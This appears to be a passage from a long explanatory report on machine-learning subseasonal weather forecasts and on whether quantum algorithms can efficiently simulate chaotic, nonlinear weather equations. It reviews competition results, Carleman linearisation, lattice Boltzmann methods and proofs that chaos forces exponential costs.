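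News reports made the gain sound larger. Winn (2026), in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, wrote that the method doubled the accuracy of a "gold-standard" model. Guan and colleagues use that term for ECMWF's physical model, for which the method improved temperature and pressure forecasts by 16 to 38% over the usual correction. Winn also reported that forecasts for this range had beaten climatology for the first time, but Guan and colleagues' figures show that ECMWF's physical model already did so for temperature and pressure after the usual correction. On its competition page, *AI Weather Quest*, the MicroEnsemble team claims twice the skill of that corrected model, but for a system that combines the new method with PoET.

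### The competition

The strongest evidence for the method comes from the AI Weather Quest, a competition in which teams send ECMWF their forecasts every week before the weather happens, so a model can't accidentally be trained on the weather it is forecasting. The team's system, MicroDuet, came first for all three quantities and both weeks in the season from September to November 2025. It beat 34 other teams, three versions of ECMWF's AI model and the physical models of six weather services.

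The gap was widest for rain and snow. All six physical models did worse than climatology, even after the usual correction. A combination of the six did better than climatology, but MicroDuet had twice the combination's skill in week 3 and three times in week 4. MicroDuet led again from December to February.

*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026), ECMWF's account of the first two seasons, confirms that MicroDuet significantly outperformed ECMWF's physical model on every measure. Joshua Talib and Jakob Schloer co-wrote both this account and the *Nature* paper, but the ranking comes from a fixed formula and public scores. The account adds that very few machine-learning systems significantly beat the leading physical models, and that all of those start from physical forecasts. In the subseasonal range, machine learning has done more to improve the use of physical simulations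 than to replace them.

### Does this overturn chaos theory?

Paul reported the result in *Popular Science* under the line "And it challenges 50 years of chaos theory in the process." Judah Cohen, an MIT climate scientist who co-wrote the paper, partly supported this claim. He told Winn that he had never completely believed Lorenz's two-week limit, and that it may have discouraged people from trying longer forecasts. He argued that the atmosphere could in theory produce endless patterns but keeps returning to certain "favorite patterns". He thinks a forecaster who sees one of them appear can predict the next, and the one after that, like falling dominoes.

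Cohen has a point about the discouragement if people took the limit to cover every kind of forecast, but Lorenz did not take it that way. In 1975 he gave a limit of a few weeks for "day-to-day weather variations", and in the same paper he explained how time-averaged weather could be predictable for longer. The new method predicts the odds for weekly averages, so its success does not contradict that limit. Guan and colleagues themselves cite Lorenz when they say that predictability changes at about two weeks.

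Recurring patterns are also compatible with chaos. Lorenz's 1963 system keeps returning to two patterns, the wings of its attractor, yet *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* uses it to illustrate how a forecast depends on the initial condition. If one weather pattern makes another more likely, forecasters can use that to estimate the odds better for the following weeks. Cohen's dominoes would challenge the limit only if each pattern determined the next so reliably that forecasters could predict the weather on particular days a month ahead. Neither the paper nor the competition tests whether they do.

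Slow influences like El Niño are one of the reasons a long-range forecast can do better than climatology. Paul also lists El Niño among the slow forces that make forecasts at this range a matter of chance, which is largely backwards.

### What the extra skill cost in computing

Probabilistic bias correction consists mostly of averages and small linear regressions, which ordinary computers handle easily. Running the ensemble of simulations it corrects takes much more computation, but the correction improved the forecasts without making those simulations longer or more exact. Fine detail also seems to matter less at this range. AIFS-SUBS has a grid spacing of about 1 degree, compared with 0.25 degrees in ECMWF's medium-range AI ensemble, yet it matches the skill of the physical ensemble from week 2 to week 6.

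More computing power would help in other ways. A better physical model would have fewer regular errors to correct, and Guan and colleagues do not present their method as a substitute for one. A larger ensemble would estimate probabilities more precisely. ECMWF's subseasonal ensemble has 101 members, so when the true chance of an event is 20%, its estimate is typically off by about 4 percentage points from sampling alone, half the 8-point shift that corresponds to a skill score of 0.03. Halving the sampling error requires four times as many simulations, so a computer that could estimate probabilities from fewer runs would be useful even if it could not predict the weather on any particular day.

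## Where do quantum speedups come from, and can they be carried over to the equations of weather?

Simulating other quantum systems, such as molecules and magnets, is one of the clearest advantages of quantum computers. Like the computer, these systems follow a linear law that preserves the overlap between states. The equations of the atmosphere are nonlinear, and researchers have tried several ways to solve such equations on a linear machine. The proven guarantees for the most developed method apply only when friction outweighs the nonlinear terms, which are far stronger than friction in the atmosphere.

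### Simulating one quantum system with another

The state of a quantum system changes according to the Schrödinger equation,

iħ d|ψ⟩/dt = H|ψ⟩,

where H, the *Hamiltonian*, describes the energies of the particles and of their interactions. H does not depend on the state, so the equation is linear. It is hard for a classical computer because of the number of amplitudes. Lloyd (1996), in *Universal Quantum Simulators*, gives the example of 40 spins, which are particles with two basic states each. Recording their joint state takes 2⁴⁰ numbers, or about a trillion, and calculating how it evolves involves a matrix with 10²⁴ entries. A quantum computer can hold the same state in 40 qubits.

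In 1982 the physicist Richard Feynman conjectured that quantum computers could imitate any quantum system whose particles interact locally, and Lloyd later proved it. In such a system H is a sum of terms, each involving only a few particles. The computer applies each term in turn for a short time t/n and repeats the round n times. In the real system all the terms act at once, so applying them in turn causes an error. This error is roughly proportional to t²/n, so it can be made as small as needed by using more rounds. Lloyd compares the method to parallel parking, in which a car cannot move sideways but can achieve the same effect through many small moves forwards and backwards.

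The speedup depends on this local structure. Lloyd found that simulating an arbitrary unitary evolution of N spins takes about 2²ᴺ operations on either a quantum or a classical computer, though the quantum computer needs less memory.

Quantum computers can also simulate chaotic quantum systems. *Dynamical simulations of many-body quantum chaos on a quantum computer* (2024) describes a simulation on 91 superconducting qubits, whose full state has 2⁹¹, or about 10²⁷, amplitudes. The researchers chose "dual-unitary" circuits, which are maximally chaotic but have exact formulas for certain correlations, so they could check the machine's results. Quantum chaos differs from chaos in the weather. In a chaotic quantum system, a disturbance of one particle spreads rapidly to all the others, but the overlap between any two states of the whole system stays fixed, whereas two nearly identical states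 of the weather become different. The Quantum Insider's *Taming Chaos* still listed weather prediction among the potential applications, on the grounds that small changes have large effects in both cases.

Air also consists of quantum particles, so Lloyd's method applies to the atmosphere in principle, but it would need at least one qubit for each of about 10⁴⁴ molecules. At that level, the butterfly effect is compatible with unitary evolution, which preserves the overlap between states. Suppose a slight change in the wind alters each molecule so little that its old and new states have an overlap of 1 − 10⁻³⁰. If the molecules are independent, the overlap for the whole atmosphere is that number raised to the power 10⁴⁴, which is effectively zero. The two atmospheres are almost perfectly distinguishable from the start, so their winds can diverge while the overlap stays near zero. Amplitude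 encoding replaces the molecules with a few dozen qubits, so two similar winds have an overlap close to 1. To follow the weather, the computer would have to reduce that overlap as the winds diverge, which unitary evolution cannot do.

### No fast-forwarding

A quantum computer might still save time if it could jump straight to the final day. This is possible for some systems, much as a formula can give a planet's position on a circular orbit a million years from now without following each lap. Berry, Ahokas and colleagues proved in *Efficient quantum algorithms for simulating sparse Hamiltonians* that no method can do this for all quantum systems. Under this result, called the *no-fast-forwarding theorem*, the number of steps must in general grow at least in proportion to the time T being simulated.

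The proof uses the problem of determining whether a hidden list of N bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Quantum computers cannot speed this up much, because they must still consult the list at least N/2 times. Berry and colleagues designed a system in which a particle hops along two parallel tracks. Between one position and the next, the tracks run straight if the corresponding bit is 0 and cross over if it is 1. They set the strengths of the hops so that the particle reaches the far end with certainty at a known time. If it ends on the opposite track from the one it started on, the number of 1s is odd.

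Simulating the particle therefore solves the odd-or-even problem. The simulator gets the layout of the tracks by querying one position at a time. Each query reveals at most two bits, so the simulator needs at least N/4 queries. With fewer, it would solve the problem faster than is possible. The simulated time, measured in units set by the strength of the interactions, is also proportional to N, so the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the simulated time.

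Berry and colleagues also found a method whose number of steps grows only slightly faster than T, so there is little room for improvement in general. *Limitations on the simulation of non-sparse Hamiltonians* (2009) extends the theorem to systems in which every state can be linked to many others. *On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation* (2023) shows that using many processors in parallel does not get around the limit in general. It also describes exceptions, such as systems whose interactions give the same result in any order, which quantum computers can fast-forward exponentially.

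The theorem also limits solvers for weather equations. The Schrödinger equation is linear, so a method that could fast-forward every linear equation could fast-forward it too, which the theorem rules out. Succi and colleagues hoped to complete a fluid simulation in a few very long steps, but unless the fluid has some special structure, each long step will take about as much computation as the short ones it replaces.

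### Equations with friction

Friction makes the evolution non-unitary, but quantum computers can handle this if the equation is linear. Suppose the equation is

dx/dt = −Ax + b,

where the matrix A describes the damping and b the driving. The simple stepping scheme for weather models then gives

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − Δt A xₖ + Δt b.

A quantum solver treats these steps as one large set of simultaneous equations, with the states at all times as unknowns, instead of working through them in order. Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd found a quantum algorithm for such sets in 2008. According to *Quantum lower bounds for simulating fluid dynamics* (Ameri, Carolan and colleagues, 2026), Dominic Berry used it for the first efficient quantum solver of linear differential equations.

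The output is a *history state*, which holds the solution at every time step, each labeled with its time. Measuring the label picks out one time at random. To make the final solution a likely result, programmers add extra steps at the end in which the solution does not change.

The running time can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of variables if two main conditions hold. First, the equations must have a small *condition number*, which measures how much the solution changes when the equations change slightly. Second, the solution must not shrink too much over time. If friction has reduced it to a millionth of its initial size, the amplitudes for the final time are tiny compared with those for the start, and the computer needs much longer to extract them.

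### Using up copies

Linear solvers cannot multiply one unknown by another. Leyton and Osborne (2008), in *A quantum algorithm to solve nonlinear differential equations*, found a way to do so with two copies of the state. The four winds encoded earlier have amplitudes 3/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 5/6. Two copies together have 16 amplitudes, one for each pair of winds. The amplitude for the pair (first, fourth) is the product of their individual amplitudes, 3/6 × 5/6 = 15/36. The 16 amplitudes therefore include all the products that a quadratic equation needs.

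Their algorithm combines these products into the state at the next time step. It turns two copies of the old state into one copy of the new state, and it usually fails, in which case both copies are lost. The chance of success is about ε²/2, where ε is a small number that depends on the equations. To be reasonably sure of one final copy after m steps, the computer must start with about

(16/ε²)ᵐ

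copies. Even with ε as large as 1, ten steps would take about a trillion copies. The computer cannot replenish its supply along the way because it cannot duplicate an unknown state.

The resources the algorithm needs grow only as a power of log N, which Leyton and Osborne rightly call an exponential improvement over classical methods. But they grow exponentially with T, as in the bottom row of the earlier running-time table. Leyton and Osborne asked whether the computer could repair and reuse the spoiled copies, which would reduce the number it needs.

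### Letting the copies interact

In *Quantum algorithm for nonlinear differential equations* (2020), Lloyd, De Palma and colleagues, including Tennie and Palmer, proposed keeping all the copies. The idea comes from the physics of very cold gases, in which thousands of atoms share the same quantum state. The gas as a whole obeys the linear Schrödinger equation, but each atom is affected by the average effect of all the others. Because the others are in the same state as the atom, that average depends on the atom's own state, which makes its equation effectively nonlinear.

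In the algorithm, n copies of the encoded state take the place of the atoms. The copies interact weakly, and each follows the desired nonlinear equation with an error proportional to 1/n. A linear solver handles the friction. Lloyd and colleagues estimate that the number of copies needs to grow only as T², so a forecast twice as long would need four times as many copies.

This estimate assumes that the solution is reasonably stable. Chaos would also amplify the errors that arise because the copies are not fully independent. Lloyd and colleagues write that their approximations "must necessarily break down if the nonlinearity leads to large exponential growth", for example when Lyapunov exponents are positive and the simulated time is long. They suggest that chaotic systems with friction may be easier to handle than linear equations whose solutions grow forever, because the directions in which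 errors grow keep changing, but they do not show that this would be enough for a long forecast.

In *Efficient quantum algorithm for dissipative nonlinear differential equations* (2020), Liu, Kolden and colleagues point out that the proposal also lacks a proof that the linear solver would run efficiently and succeed often enough. They prove this for their own algorithm, for a restricted class of equations.

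### Carleman linearisation

Liu and colleagues used a technique that the Swedish mathematician Torsten Carleman published in 1932. *Carleman linearisation* treats every product of the variables as a new variable. It is easiest to follow with a single unknown:

du/dt = −u + Ru².

The term −u is friction and Ru² is the nonlinear term. Define y₁ = u, y₂ = u² and y₃ = u³. By the chain rule, the rate of change of u² is 2u · du/dt, which equals −2u² + 2Ru³. Continuing in this way gives

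dy₁/dt = −y₁ + R y₂

dy₂/dt = −2y₂ + 2R y₃

dy₃/dt = −3y₃ + 3R y₄

and so on. Every equation is now linear, but each one refers to the next, so the list never ends. To get a finite set, one cuts it off. Keeping three equations means dropping y₄, so that the third becomes dy₃/dt = −3y₃. One can then solve the third equation, put the result into the second, and put that result into the first.

Suppose u starts at u₀, and write a for R u₀ (1 − e⁻ᵗ). The three equations give

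y₁ = u₀ e⁻ᵗ (1 + a + a²),

while the exact solution is

u = u₀ e⁻ᵗ / (1 − a) = u₀ e⁻ᵗ (1 + a + a² + a³ + …).

Keeping C equations reproduces the first C terms of this series. The omitted terms add up to aᶜ times the exact solution, so the relative error is |a|ᶜ. If u₀ is 1 or −1, |a| starts at zero and approaches R over time. For R below 1, the error always stays below Rᶜ, and each extra equation reduces it.

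The table gives the error at late times for a solution that starts at −1, as a multiple of the true value.

| R | 3 equations | 10 equations | 30 equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 17 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 1 billion |

For R above 1, adding equations eventually makes the answer worse, even though the true solution decays smoothly to zero. With R = 2, the method works until |a| reaches 1 at t = ln 2 (about 0.69) and fails after that. If u starts at +1 instead, the true solution itself becomes infinite at that time.

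With many variables, Carleman linearisation needs all their products. The 8.9 billion values of an ECMWF forecast have about 8 × 10¹⁹ products of two and 7 × 10²⁹ products of three. No classical computer could store them, but 100 qubits have enough amplitudes to do so. The method therefore suits a quantum computer, which needs about 33 more qubits for each extra level of products.

### What R measures

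Liu and colleagues consider equations of the form

du/dt = F₂(u ⊗ u) + F₁u + F₀,

where u is the list of all N variables and u ⊗ u is the list of all products of two of them. F₂ contains the coefficients of the nonlinear terms, F₁ those of the linear terms, including friction, and F₀ is the outside driving. They define the *nonlinearity ratio* as

R = (‖u₀‖ ‖F₂‖ + ‖F₀‖/‖u₀‖) / |Re λ₁|.

The bars ‖ ‖ denote size, u₀ is the initial condition, and |Re λ₁| is the rate at which friction damps the most weakly damped pattern. R therefore measures how strong the nonlinear terms and the driving are relative to the weakest friction in the system. In the one-variable example, with u₀ = 1, it equals the R in the equation.

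They proved that when R is below 1, and the driving is not too strong compared with the nonlinear terms, a quantum computer can prepare a state that encodes the solution at time T in a number of steps that grows roughly as

T² q / ε,

multiplied by powers of log T, log N and log(1/ε). Here ε is the allowed error, and q is the size of the initial state divided by the size of the final one. The time is thus polynomial in both T and log N, whereas Leyton and Osborne's was exponential in T. Liu and colleagues also argue that no classical algorithm is likely to match it, since one that did could efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers solve efficiently.

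The factor q excludes some equations that satisfy the condition on R. Without an outside force, friction makes the solution decay exponentially, so q grows exponentially with T. The algorithm is most useful when such a force keeps the solution from dying away, as sunlight does for the atmosphere.

Some real problems meet the condition on R. For a model of the early spread of COVID-19 in a city of ten million people, Liu and colleagues calculated R = 0.956. To get R below 1, they had to assume that the city vaccinated more than 19% of its susceptible residents every day.

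Liu and colleagues wrote that the condition might rule out chaos, but that they had no proof. Their bounds suggest that it does. When R is below 1, the solution eventually settles at a size below |Re λ₁|/(2‖F₂‖). If friction damps every state at least at the rate |Re λ₁|, as their derivation assumes, friction pulls two neighbouring solutions together faster than the nonlinear terms can push them apart, so no Lyapunov exponent can be positive. Unlike the weather, a fluid that meets the condition would therefore be predictable far ahead even from imperfect measurements.

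### The atmosphere's Reynolds number

Liu and colleagues compare R to the Reynolds number, the ratio of a flow's inertia to its viscosity:

Re = UL/ν,

where U is a typical speed, L a typical length and ν the viscosity. A weather system 1,000 km across with winds of 10 metres per second has a Reynolds number of about 7 × 10¹¹. To bring Re below 1, the air would have to move at about a millimetre per second in a space a centimetre across.

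R is only loosely comparable to the Reynolds number, because it also depends on the grid and on the driving. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a flow with a Reynolds number of 20 had an R of about 44. Ameri and colleagues note that R is infinite for a fluid with no friction.

Weather models do not use the air's true viscosity. They cannot represent swirls smaller than the grid, so they remove energy at the grid scale, which acts like a much larger viscosity. By the turbulence law for the speed of swirls, the effective Reynolds number is then about (L/Δx)^(4/3), where L is the size of the weather system and Δx is the grid spacing. For a 1,000 km system on a 9 km grid, that is roughly 500. Using this effective value narrows the gap for the method enormously, but 500 is still far above 1.

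An R below 1 is sufficient for the method to work, but not necessary. Liu and colleagues' test with R ≈ 44 used the *Burgers equation*, a one-dimensional model of a fluid, on 16 grid points. The error shrank exponentially as they went from one to four levels of products, although their theorem did not guarantee this. *Limitations for Quantum Algorithms to Solve Turbulent and Chaotic Systems* (Lewis, Eidenbenz and colleagues, 2023) confirms that Carleman linearisation can work for arbitrarily long times in some equations with R of 1 or more, but also proves that the worst such equations take exponential time.

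### Extending the guarantee

Much of the research since 2020 has gone into making the algorithm faster or extending it to a wider class of equations. *Quantum algorithms for stochastic nonlinear differential equations* (Bravyi, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. Hari Krovi, and later Pedro Costa and colleagues, reduced the dependence on T from roughly T² to nearly T, close to the limit set by the no-fast-forwarding theorem. They also exponentially reduced the computation needed for high accuracy. Other researchers extended the method to equations with products of more than two variables, and to chemical reactions in which the substances also diffuse.

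Several groups have relaxed the condition on R. Liu and coauthors showed that for reaction-diffusion equations, it is enough to limit the largest single value in the solution instead of its total size, which grows as the grid becomes finer. *Quantum Algorithms for Nonlinear Dynamics* (2024) replaces the requirement of friction with a "no-resonance" condition on the natural rates of the equation's linear part. *Quantum Algorithms for Nonlinear Differential Equations via Pivot-Shifted Carleman Linearization* (2026) uses variables that measure departures from a chosen reference state, the pivot, instead of from zero. When the departures are small, their products are smaller still, so dropping the higher-order products causes less error. The obvious reference state for weather would be climatology, but the weather's departures from climatology do not stay small.

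As far as Bravyi and colleagues know, every rigorous guarantee for a Carleman algorithm still requires the nonlinearity to stay below some threshold. Their own algorithm avoids this restriction by adding random noise to the equations and estimating averages instead of following one solution.

### Fluids as colliding particles

Other researchers have changed the description of the fluid instead. The *lattice Boltzmann method*, which engineers already use on classical computers, replaces the fluid with imaginary particles that move between grid points in a few fixed directions. In each time step, the particles move to neighbouring points and then collide, which brings the mix of directions at each point closer to equilibrium. The movement is exactly linear, so the only nonlinear terms are in the collisions, and they involve only the values at a single point.

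These terms are also small when the flow is much slower than sound. Their relative size is about the square of the *Mach number*, which is the flow speed divided by the speed of sound. For a wind of 10 metres per second, the square is about 0.001, whatever the Reynolds number. According to Ameri and colleagues, this approach became popular because researchers conjectured that it could handle slow flows at arbitrarily high Reynolds numbers. But collisions conserve momentum, so they do little to damp large-scale motion, and a small nonlinear effect can build up over many steps.

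The most thorough test of the idea comes from the quantum computing company PsiQuantum and the aircraft maker Airbus. In *An end-to-end quantum algorithm for nonlinear fluid dynamics with bounded quantum advantage*, Jennings, Korzekwa and colleagues (2025) first examined three earlier proposals. One did not include the full dynamics, another did not check the error from linearisation, and in the third that error did not shrink with more levels. None soundly estimated the condition number, which can cancel the whole speedup. The earlier methods also needed very short time steps and extracted their results inefficiently.

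Jennings and colleagues redesigned the algorithm to fix the time steps and the readout, then estimated its total cost. They proved that the condition number must grow at least as fast as √N × T, while the running time of a classical simulation grows as N × T. This reduces the exponential speedup in N to at most a quadratic one and leaves no speedup in T. Succi and colleagues estimated that simulating the whole atmosphere would take 10²⁷ grid points and 10⁴⁰ operations. In the best case, the quantum algorithm would still need about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take ten billion years at a billion operations per second.

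Their numerical tests suggest a smaller gain. The table shows how they expect the computation needed to simulate a two-dimensional flow to grow with the Reynolds number.

| Calculation | Growth of cost |
|---|---|
| Classical simulation | Re^2.25 |
| Quantum, average over the whole flow | Re^1.94 |
| Quantum, drag on an object | Re^2.31 |

Other things being equal, the quantum computer would be about nine times faster at calculating an average at a Reynolds number of 1,000, and slightly slower at calculating the drag. Jennings and colleagues call this a "modest quantum advantage" and expect it only where users can tolerate fairly large errors.

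They also found a threshold Reynolds number above which adding levels increases the error, as in the lower half of the table for the one-variable equation. The threshold was about 100 for one-dimensional flows. They estimate that it is at least ten times higher in two dimensions and expect it to be higher still in three. A weather model with an effective Reynolds number of 500 would fall below the two-dimensional threshold, but their two-dimensional tests went only up to 250 and used simple patterns of vortices in a box without walls. Weather is a much harder test of whether the error remains small, because sunlight continually drives it and it stays chaotic.

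Later proposals address particular steps of the calculation. *Quantum lattice Boltzmann method for several time steps* (2025) presents a scheme whose complexity per step grows as the square of log N, but agrees that Jennings and colleagues' results rule out an advantage for general problems at high Reynolds numbers. *Representation-split Carleman lattice Boltzmann with near-unit step success probability on quantum computers* (2026) addresses the low chance of success per step that undermined Succi and colleagues' scheme. *Explicit Quantum Circuit Simulation of Nonlinear 1-Dimensional Fluid with Carleman-linearized Boltzmann Method* (2026) gives a complete gate-by-gate circuit for a one-dimensional fluid with three particle velocities and products of at most two variables. *A Demonstration of Quantum Circuit Implementation for Obstacle Flow* (2026) does something similar for flow past an obstacle.

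Ameri and colleagues have proved that, in the worst case, a quantum computer simulating a fluid without viscosity needs a number of copies of the initial state that grows exponentially with T. They expect a similar result for viscous fluids at high Reynolds numbers, but leave open the possibility that quantum computers could efficiently simulate special classes of fluids even when R is large.

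## Why does chaos make the running time of these quantum algorithms grow exponentially?

Chaos makes similar weather patterns diverge, but no quantum operation can make the similar quantum states that encode them easier to distinguish. A quantum algorithm can therefore reproduce the divergence only if it starts with many copies of the initial state, and the number of copies it needs grows exponentially with the length of the forecast.

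### Telling two states apart

In the earlier example, the four winds were 3, 1, 1 and 5 metres per second. Raising the first to 3.1 gives an encoded state whose overlap with the original is 0.9999, or 1 − ε with ε = 0.0001. The probability that a measurement gives "first grid point" rises from 25.0% to 26.2%. Detecting a difference that small takes thousands of copies of the encoded state, just as a poll would need thousands of respondents.

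Overlaps multiply, so k copies of one state have an overlap of (1 − ε)ᵏ with k copies of the other. Liu and colleagues combine this rule with the *Helstrom bound*, which gives the success rate of the best possible measurement, to show that telling the two states apart reliably takes on the order of 1/ε copies. Identifying the wind pattern correctly nine times in ten takes about 5,000 copies.

Processing the copies before measuring them does not reduce the number needed. Ameri and colleagues use a standard theorem that no physical operation can make two quantum states more distinguishable. The theorem covers circuits of any length, extra qubits and measurements partway through. Lewis and colleagues discuss measurement separately, because a computer can produce nonlinear effects by measuring some of its qubits and keeping only certain outcomes. They conclude that this does not help either,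 because telling the states apart still takes the same number of copies.

### From chaos to copies

The separation between two encoded states is the length of the difference between their lists of amplitudes. Their overlap is 1 − ε, where ε is half the square of that separation. Suppose the four winds belonged to a chaotic system in which small differences double every two days. The states encoding the two wind patterns start 0.014 apart, and after about six doublings, or 12 days, they are 1 apart. Their overlap has then fallen to ½, and a single measurement can distinguish them correctly 93 times in 100.

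Now suppose an algorithm could turn k copies of either initial state into one copy of the matching state for day 12. An operator could then identify the initial pattern by measuring the output. Since no operation makes states easier to tell apart, the k copies must already have had an overlap of ½ or less. So 0.9999ᵏ ≤ ½, and k must be about 7,000 or more.

A longer forecast needs more copies because it has to separate patterns that start even closer together. Two states reach a separation of 1 at time T if they start e^(−λT) apart, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Their ε is half the square of that, so the number of copies grows as

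k ∝ 1/ε ∝ e^(2λT).

With a two-day doubling time, the separation grows by a factor of 2^(T/2) in T days, and the number of copies grows as 2ᵀ.

| Length of forecast | Growth of a small difference | Copies needed, at least roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 6 times | 32 |
| 14 days | 128 times | 16,000 |
| 30 days | 33,000 times | 1 billion |
| 60 days | 1 billion times | 10¹⁸ |

Ameri and colleagues give a version of the bound that allows for errors in the output:

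k ≥ ((D_T − 2η) / D₀)².

Here D₀ and D_T measure how distinguishable the two states are at the start and at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1. η is the error the user accepts. If the final states are fully distinguishable, accepting an error of 0.1 lowers the minimum by about a third, but the minimum still grows exponentially. The formula holds no matter how the algorithm works.

For short forecasts the minimum number of copies is small, and even 16,000 might be feasible, but Leyton and Osborne's method needs far more, about a trillion for ten time steps. A two-day doubling time is also too long for a detailed weather model. In the storm-resolving ICON simulation described earlier, the squared difference in wind grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. The number of copies needed grows with this squared difference, so an algorithm accurate enough to reproduce that growth would need about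 100,000 copies for half a day of weather.

### What a quantum computer could do with chaos

A quantum computer that could follow chaos with only a few copies could also solve problems unrelated to weather. In *Nonlinear quantum mechanics implies polynomial-time solution for NP-complete and #P problems*, Abrams and Lloyd (1998) asked what a quantum computer could do if quantum mechanics were slightly nonlinear. They assumed a single-qubit operation with a positive Lyapunov exponent, which means that repeating it drives nearby states apart exponentially.

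Their method would quickly find out whether one of 50 million books contains an "X". The computer numbers the books with 26 qubits, puts all the numbers in superposition and looks up every book in a single step. It then reverses the superposition and measures the 26 qubits. With a probability of at least 1 in 4, this leaves one further qubit in a useful state. If no book contains the X, that qubit is exactly |0⟩. If one does, the qubit also has an amplitude of about 1 in 67 million for |1⟩.

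An ordinary measurement would almost never reveal such a small amplitude. But if the nonlinear operation doubled the difference each time, about 26 repetitions would make it easy to detect. The computer could then determine whether the X exists with one look-up, or a handful if the first attempts failed. The best possible search under ordinary quantum mechanics takes about 7,000 look-ups.

The same method would quickly solve *NP-complete* problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, whose solutions are easy to check but which nobody knows how to solve efficiently. It would also count a problem's solutions. Scott Aaronson explains in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* that error-free nonlinear operations would go further, solving every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer takes. He adds that most nonlinear versions of quantum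 mechanics would allow faster-than-light signals.

Experiments have confirmed to high accuracy that quantum mechanics is linear, and Abrams and Lloyd took their result as further evidence that it is exactly linear. Their result makes it very unlikely that a quantum computer could efficiently simulate every nonlinear equation. The copy-counting argument is firmer because it does not depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard.

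Some physical systems do follow nonlinear equations approximately, including the very cold gases that inspired the algorithm of Lloyd, De Palma and colleagues. Childs and Young (2015), in *Optimal state discrimination and unstructured search in nonlinear quantum mechanics*, found the fastest way to use the equation for such a gas, the Gross–Pitaevskii equation, to separate two states of a qubit. States with overlap 1 − ε become perfectly distinguishable in a time proportional to

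(1/g) log(1/ε),

where g is the strength of the nonlinearity. A wide class of other nonlinear equations behaves the same way.

Real atoms obey linear quantum mechanics, so they cannot keep driving states apart indefinitely. Childs and Young conclude that the equation can describe a gas of n atoms only up to a time of about (1/g) log n. The algorithm uses copies of the weather state in place of the atoms. When the nonlinear terms drive states apart, n copies therefore suffice only for a time proportional to log n, so the number of copies must grow exponentially with T rather than as T². Lewis and colleagues likewise expect the algorithm's running time to grow exponentially when the nonlinearity is too strong.

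### Which equations are provably hard?

The first proof for equations of the kind used in Carleman linearisation came from Liu and colleagues. They showed that some equations with a nonlinearity ratio R of √2 or more take any quantum algorithm exponential time. Their example has just two variables, each of which obeys the same equation as the earlier one-variable example,

du/dt = −u + Ru².

With R = √2, friction and growth balance at u = 1/√2. If both variables start there, they stay there. If one starts slightly higher and the other slightly lower, so that their state has an overlap of 1 − ε with the balanced state, the first grows towards infinity while the second decays. After a time T of about ½ ln(1/ε), the first is at least twice the second and the overlap has fallen to 0.95 or less. The algorithm needs about 1/ε copies of the starting state, which is proportional to e^(2T).

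This system has only two variables, too few for chaos, but its unstable balance is enough to make the equation hard. Liu and colleagues also note that their example can be solved in exponential time, because Carleman linearisation works if one keeps enough levels of products.

Their algorithm works for R below 1, which left the range from 1 to √2 unexplained. Lewis and colleagues closed the gap by replacing the second equation with

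du₂/dt = −2u₂ − u₁.

With R = 1, if u₁ starts at exactly 1, it stays there and u₂ settles at −½. If u₁ starts slightly lower, both variables eventually decay, and u₂ becomes equal and opposite to u₁. An encoded state records only the ratio of u₁ to u₂, which approaches −2 in the first case and −1 in the second. The overlap between the two encoded states falls below 0.95 within a time of 3 ln(1/ε). Therefore, no guarantee based on R alone can extend to R = 1 or beyond, although many individual equations with a larger R remain easy.

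Lewis and colleagues then applied the argument to chaotic systems of any size. They conclude that every quantum algorithm that outputs the solution as an amplitude-encoded state takes exponential time if the system has a positive Lyapunov exponent, its solutions do not grow exponentially in size, and its attractor surrounds the origin, the point where all variables are zero.

The condition about the origin is needed because amplitudes record the proportions among the variables but not their overall size. Suppose a computer stores air temperatures in kelvins, all between 260 and 300. Any two temperature patterns then have an overlap of about 0.99 or more, however chaotic the weather is. This does not help the forecaster, who would need many copies of the *output* to tell a cold spell from a heatwave. Storing departures from climatology, which vary around zero, makes different patterns easier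 to tell apart but brings back the exponential number of copies.

A system can be hard to simulate from one starting state and easy from another. Lewis and colleagues show this with three equations that have both a chaotic region and a stable resting point. From a chaotic starting state, with R = 100,000, keeping up to five levels of products did not reduce the error, which soon grew out of control. The Lyapunov exponent was about 0.1, so the minimum number of copies grows by a factor of about 500 million over 100 time units. From a state near the resting point, with R = 1,305, even a few levels kept the error small throughout the test. The weather is much more like the first case because it stays on a chaotic attractor instead of settling down.

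### Proofs for fluids

Ameri and colleagues have two criticisms of the argument about chaos. First, the argument relies on linearised equations, which describe how two trajectories separate only while they are very close, and they may not keep separating in the same way once they are far apart. Second, Lewis and colleagues gave only qualitative reasons for thinking that turbulent fluids meet their conditions. A proof would be difficult because nobody can calculate the Lyapunov exponent of a turbulent flow, or even locate its chaotic attractor, by mathematics alone.

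Using an instability instead of chaos avoids both problems. A pencil balanced on its point is not chaotic, but the slightest tilt grows exponentially. In a fluid, one can write down the balanced state exactly and prove limits on how fast a disturbance grows. Many non-chaotic systems also have unstable balanced states, so the method could apply more widely.

Ameri and colleagues' balanced state is a two-dimensional fluid without viscosity, which obeys the Euler equations. It flows in parallel streams of alternating direction, in a square whose opposite edges are joined. The streams flow forever if nothing disturbs them. A wavy disturbance grows if its waves are long enough compared with the width of the streams. Ameri and colleagues also checked one case numerically, with two streams in each direction and one wave across the square. Their formulas imply that the disturbance in this case doubles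 in about a fifth of the time the fastest fluid takes to cross the square.

They first solved the linearised equations for the disturbance, then proved a limit on how far the true flow can depart from that solution. The limit depends on special properties of two-dimensional flow, such as the conservation of *vorticity*, the local spin of the fluid. They used this limit to prove that the number of copies must grow exponentially with T.

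This theorem applies only to algorithms whose error is exponentially small in T. The bound on the true flow becomes too loose while the separation between the two flows, though it has grown exponentially, is still tiny. An algorithm with a larger error could give the same output for both flows, so the theorem does not constrain it. This condition matters because no forecaster needs such accuracy, but Ameri and colleagues expect that a tighter estimate would remove it.

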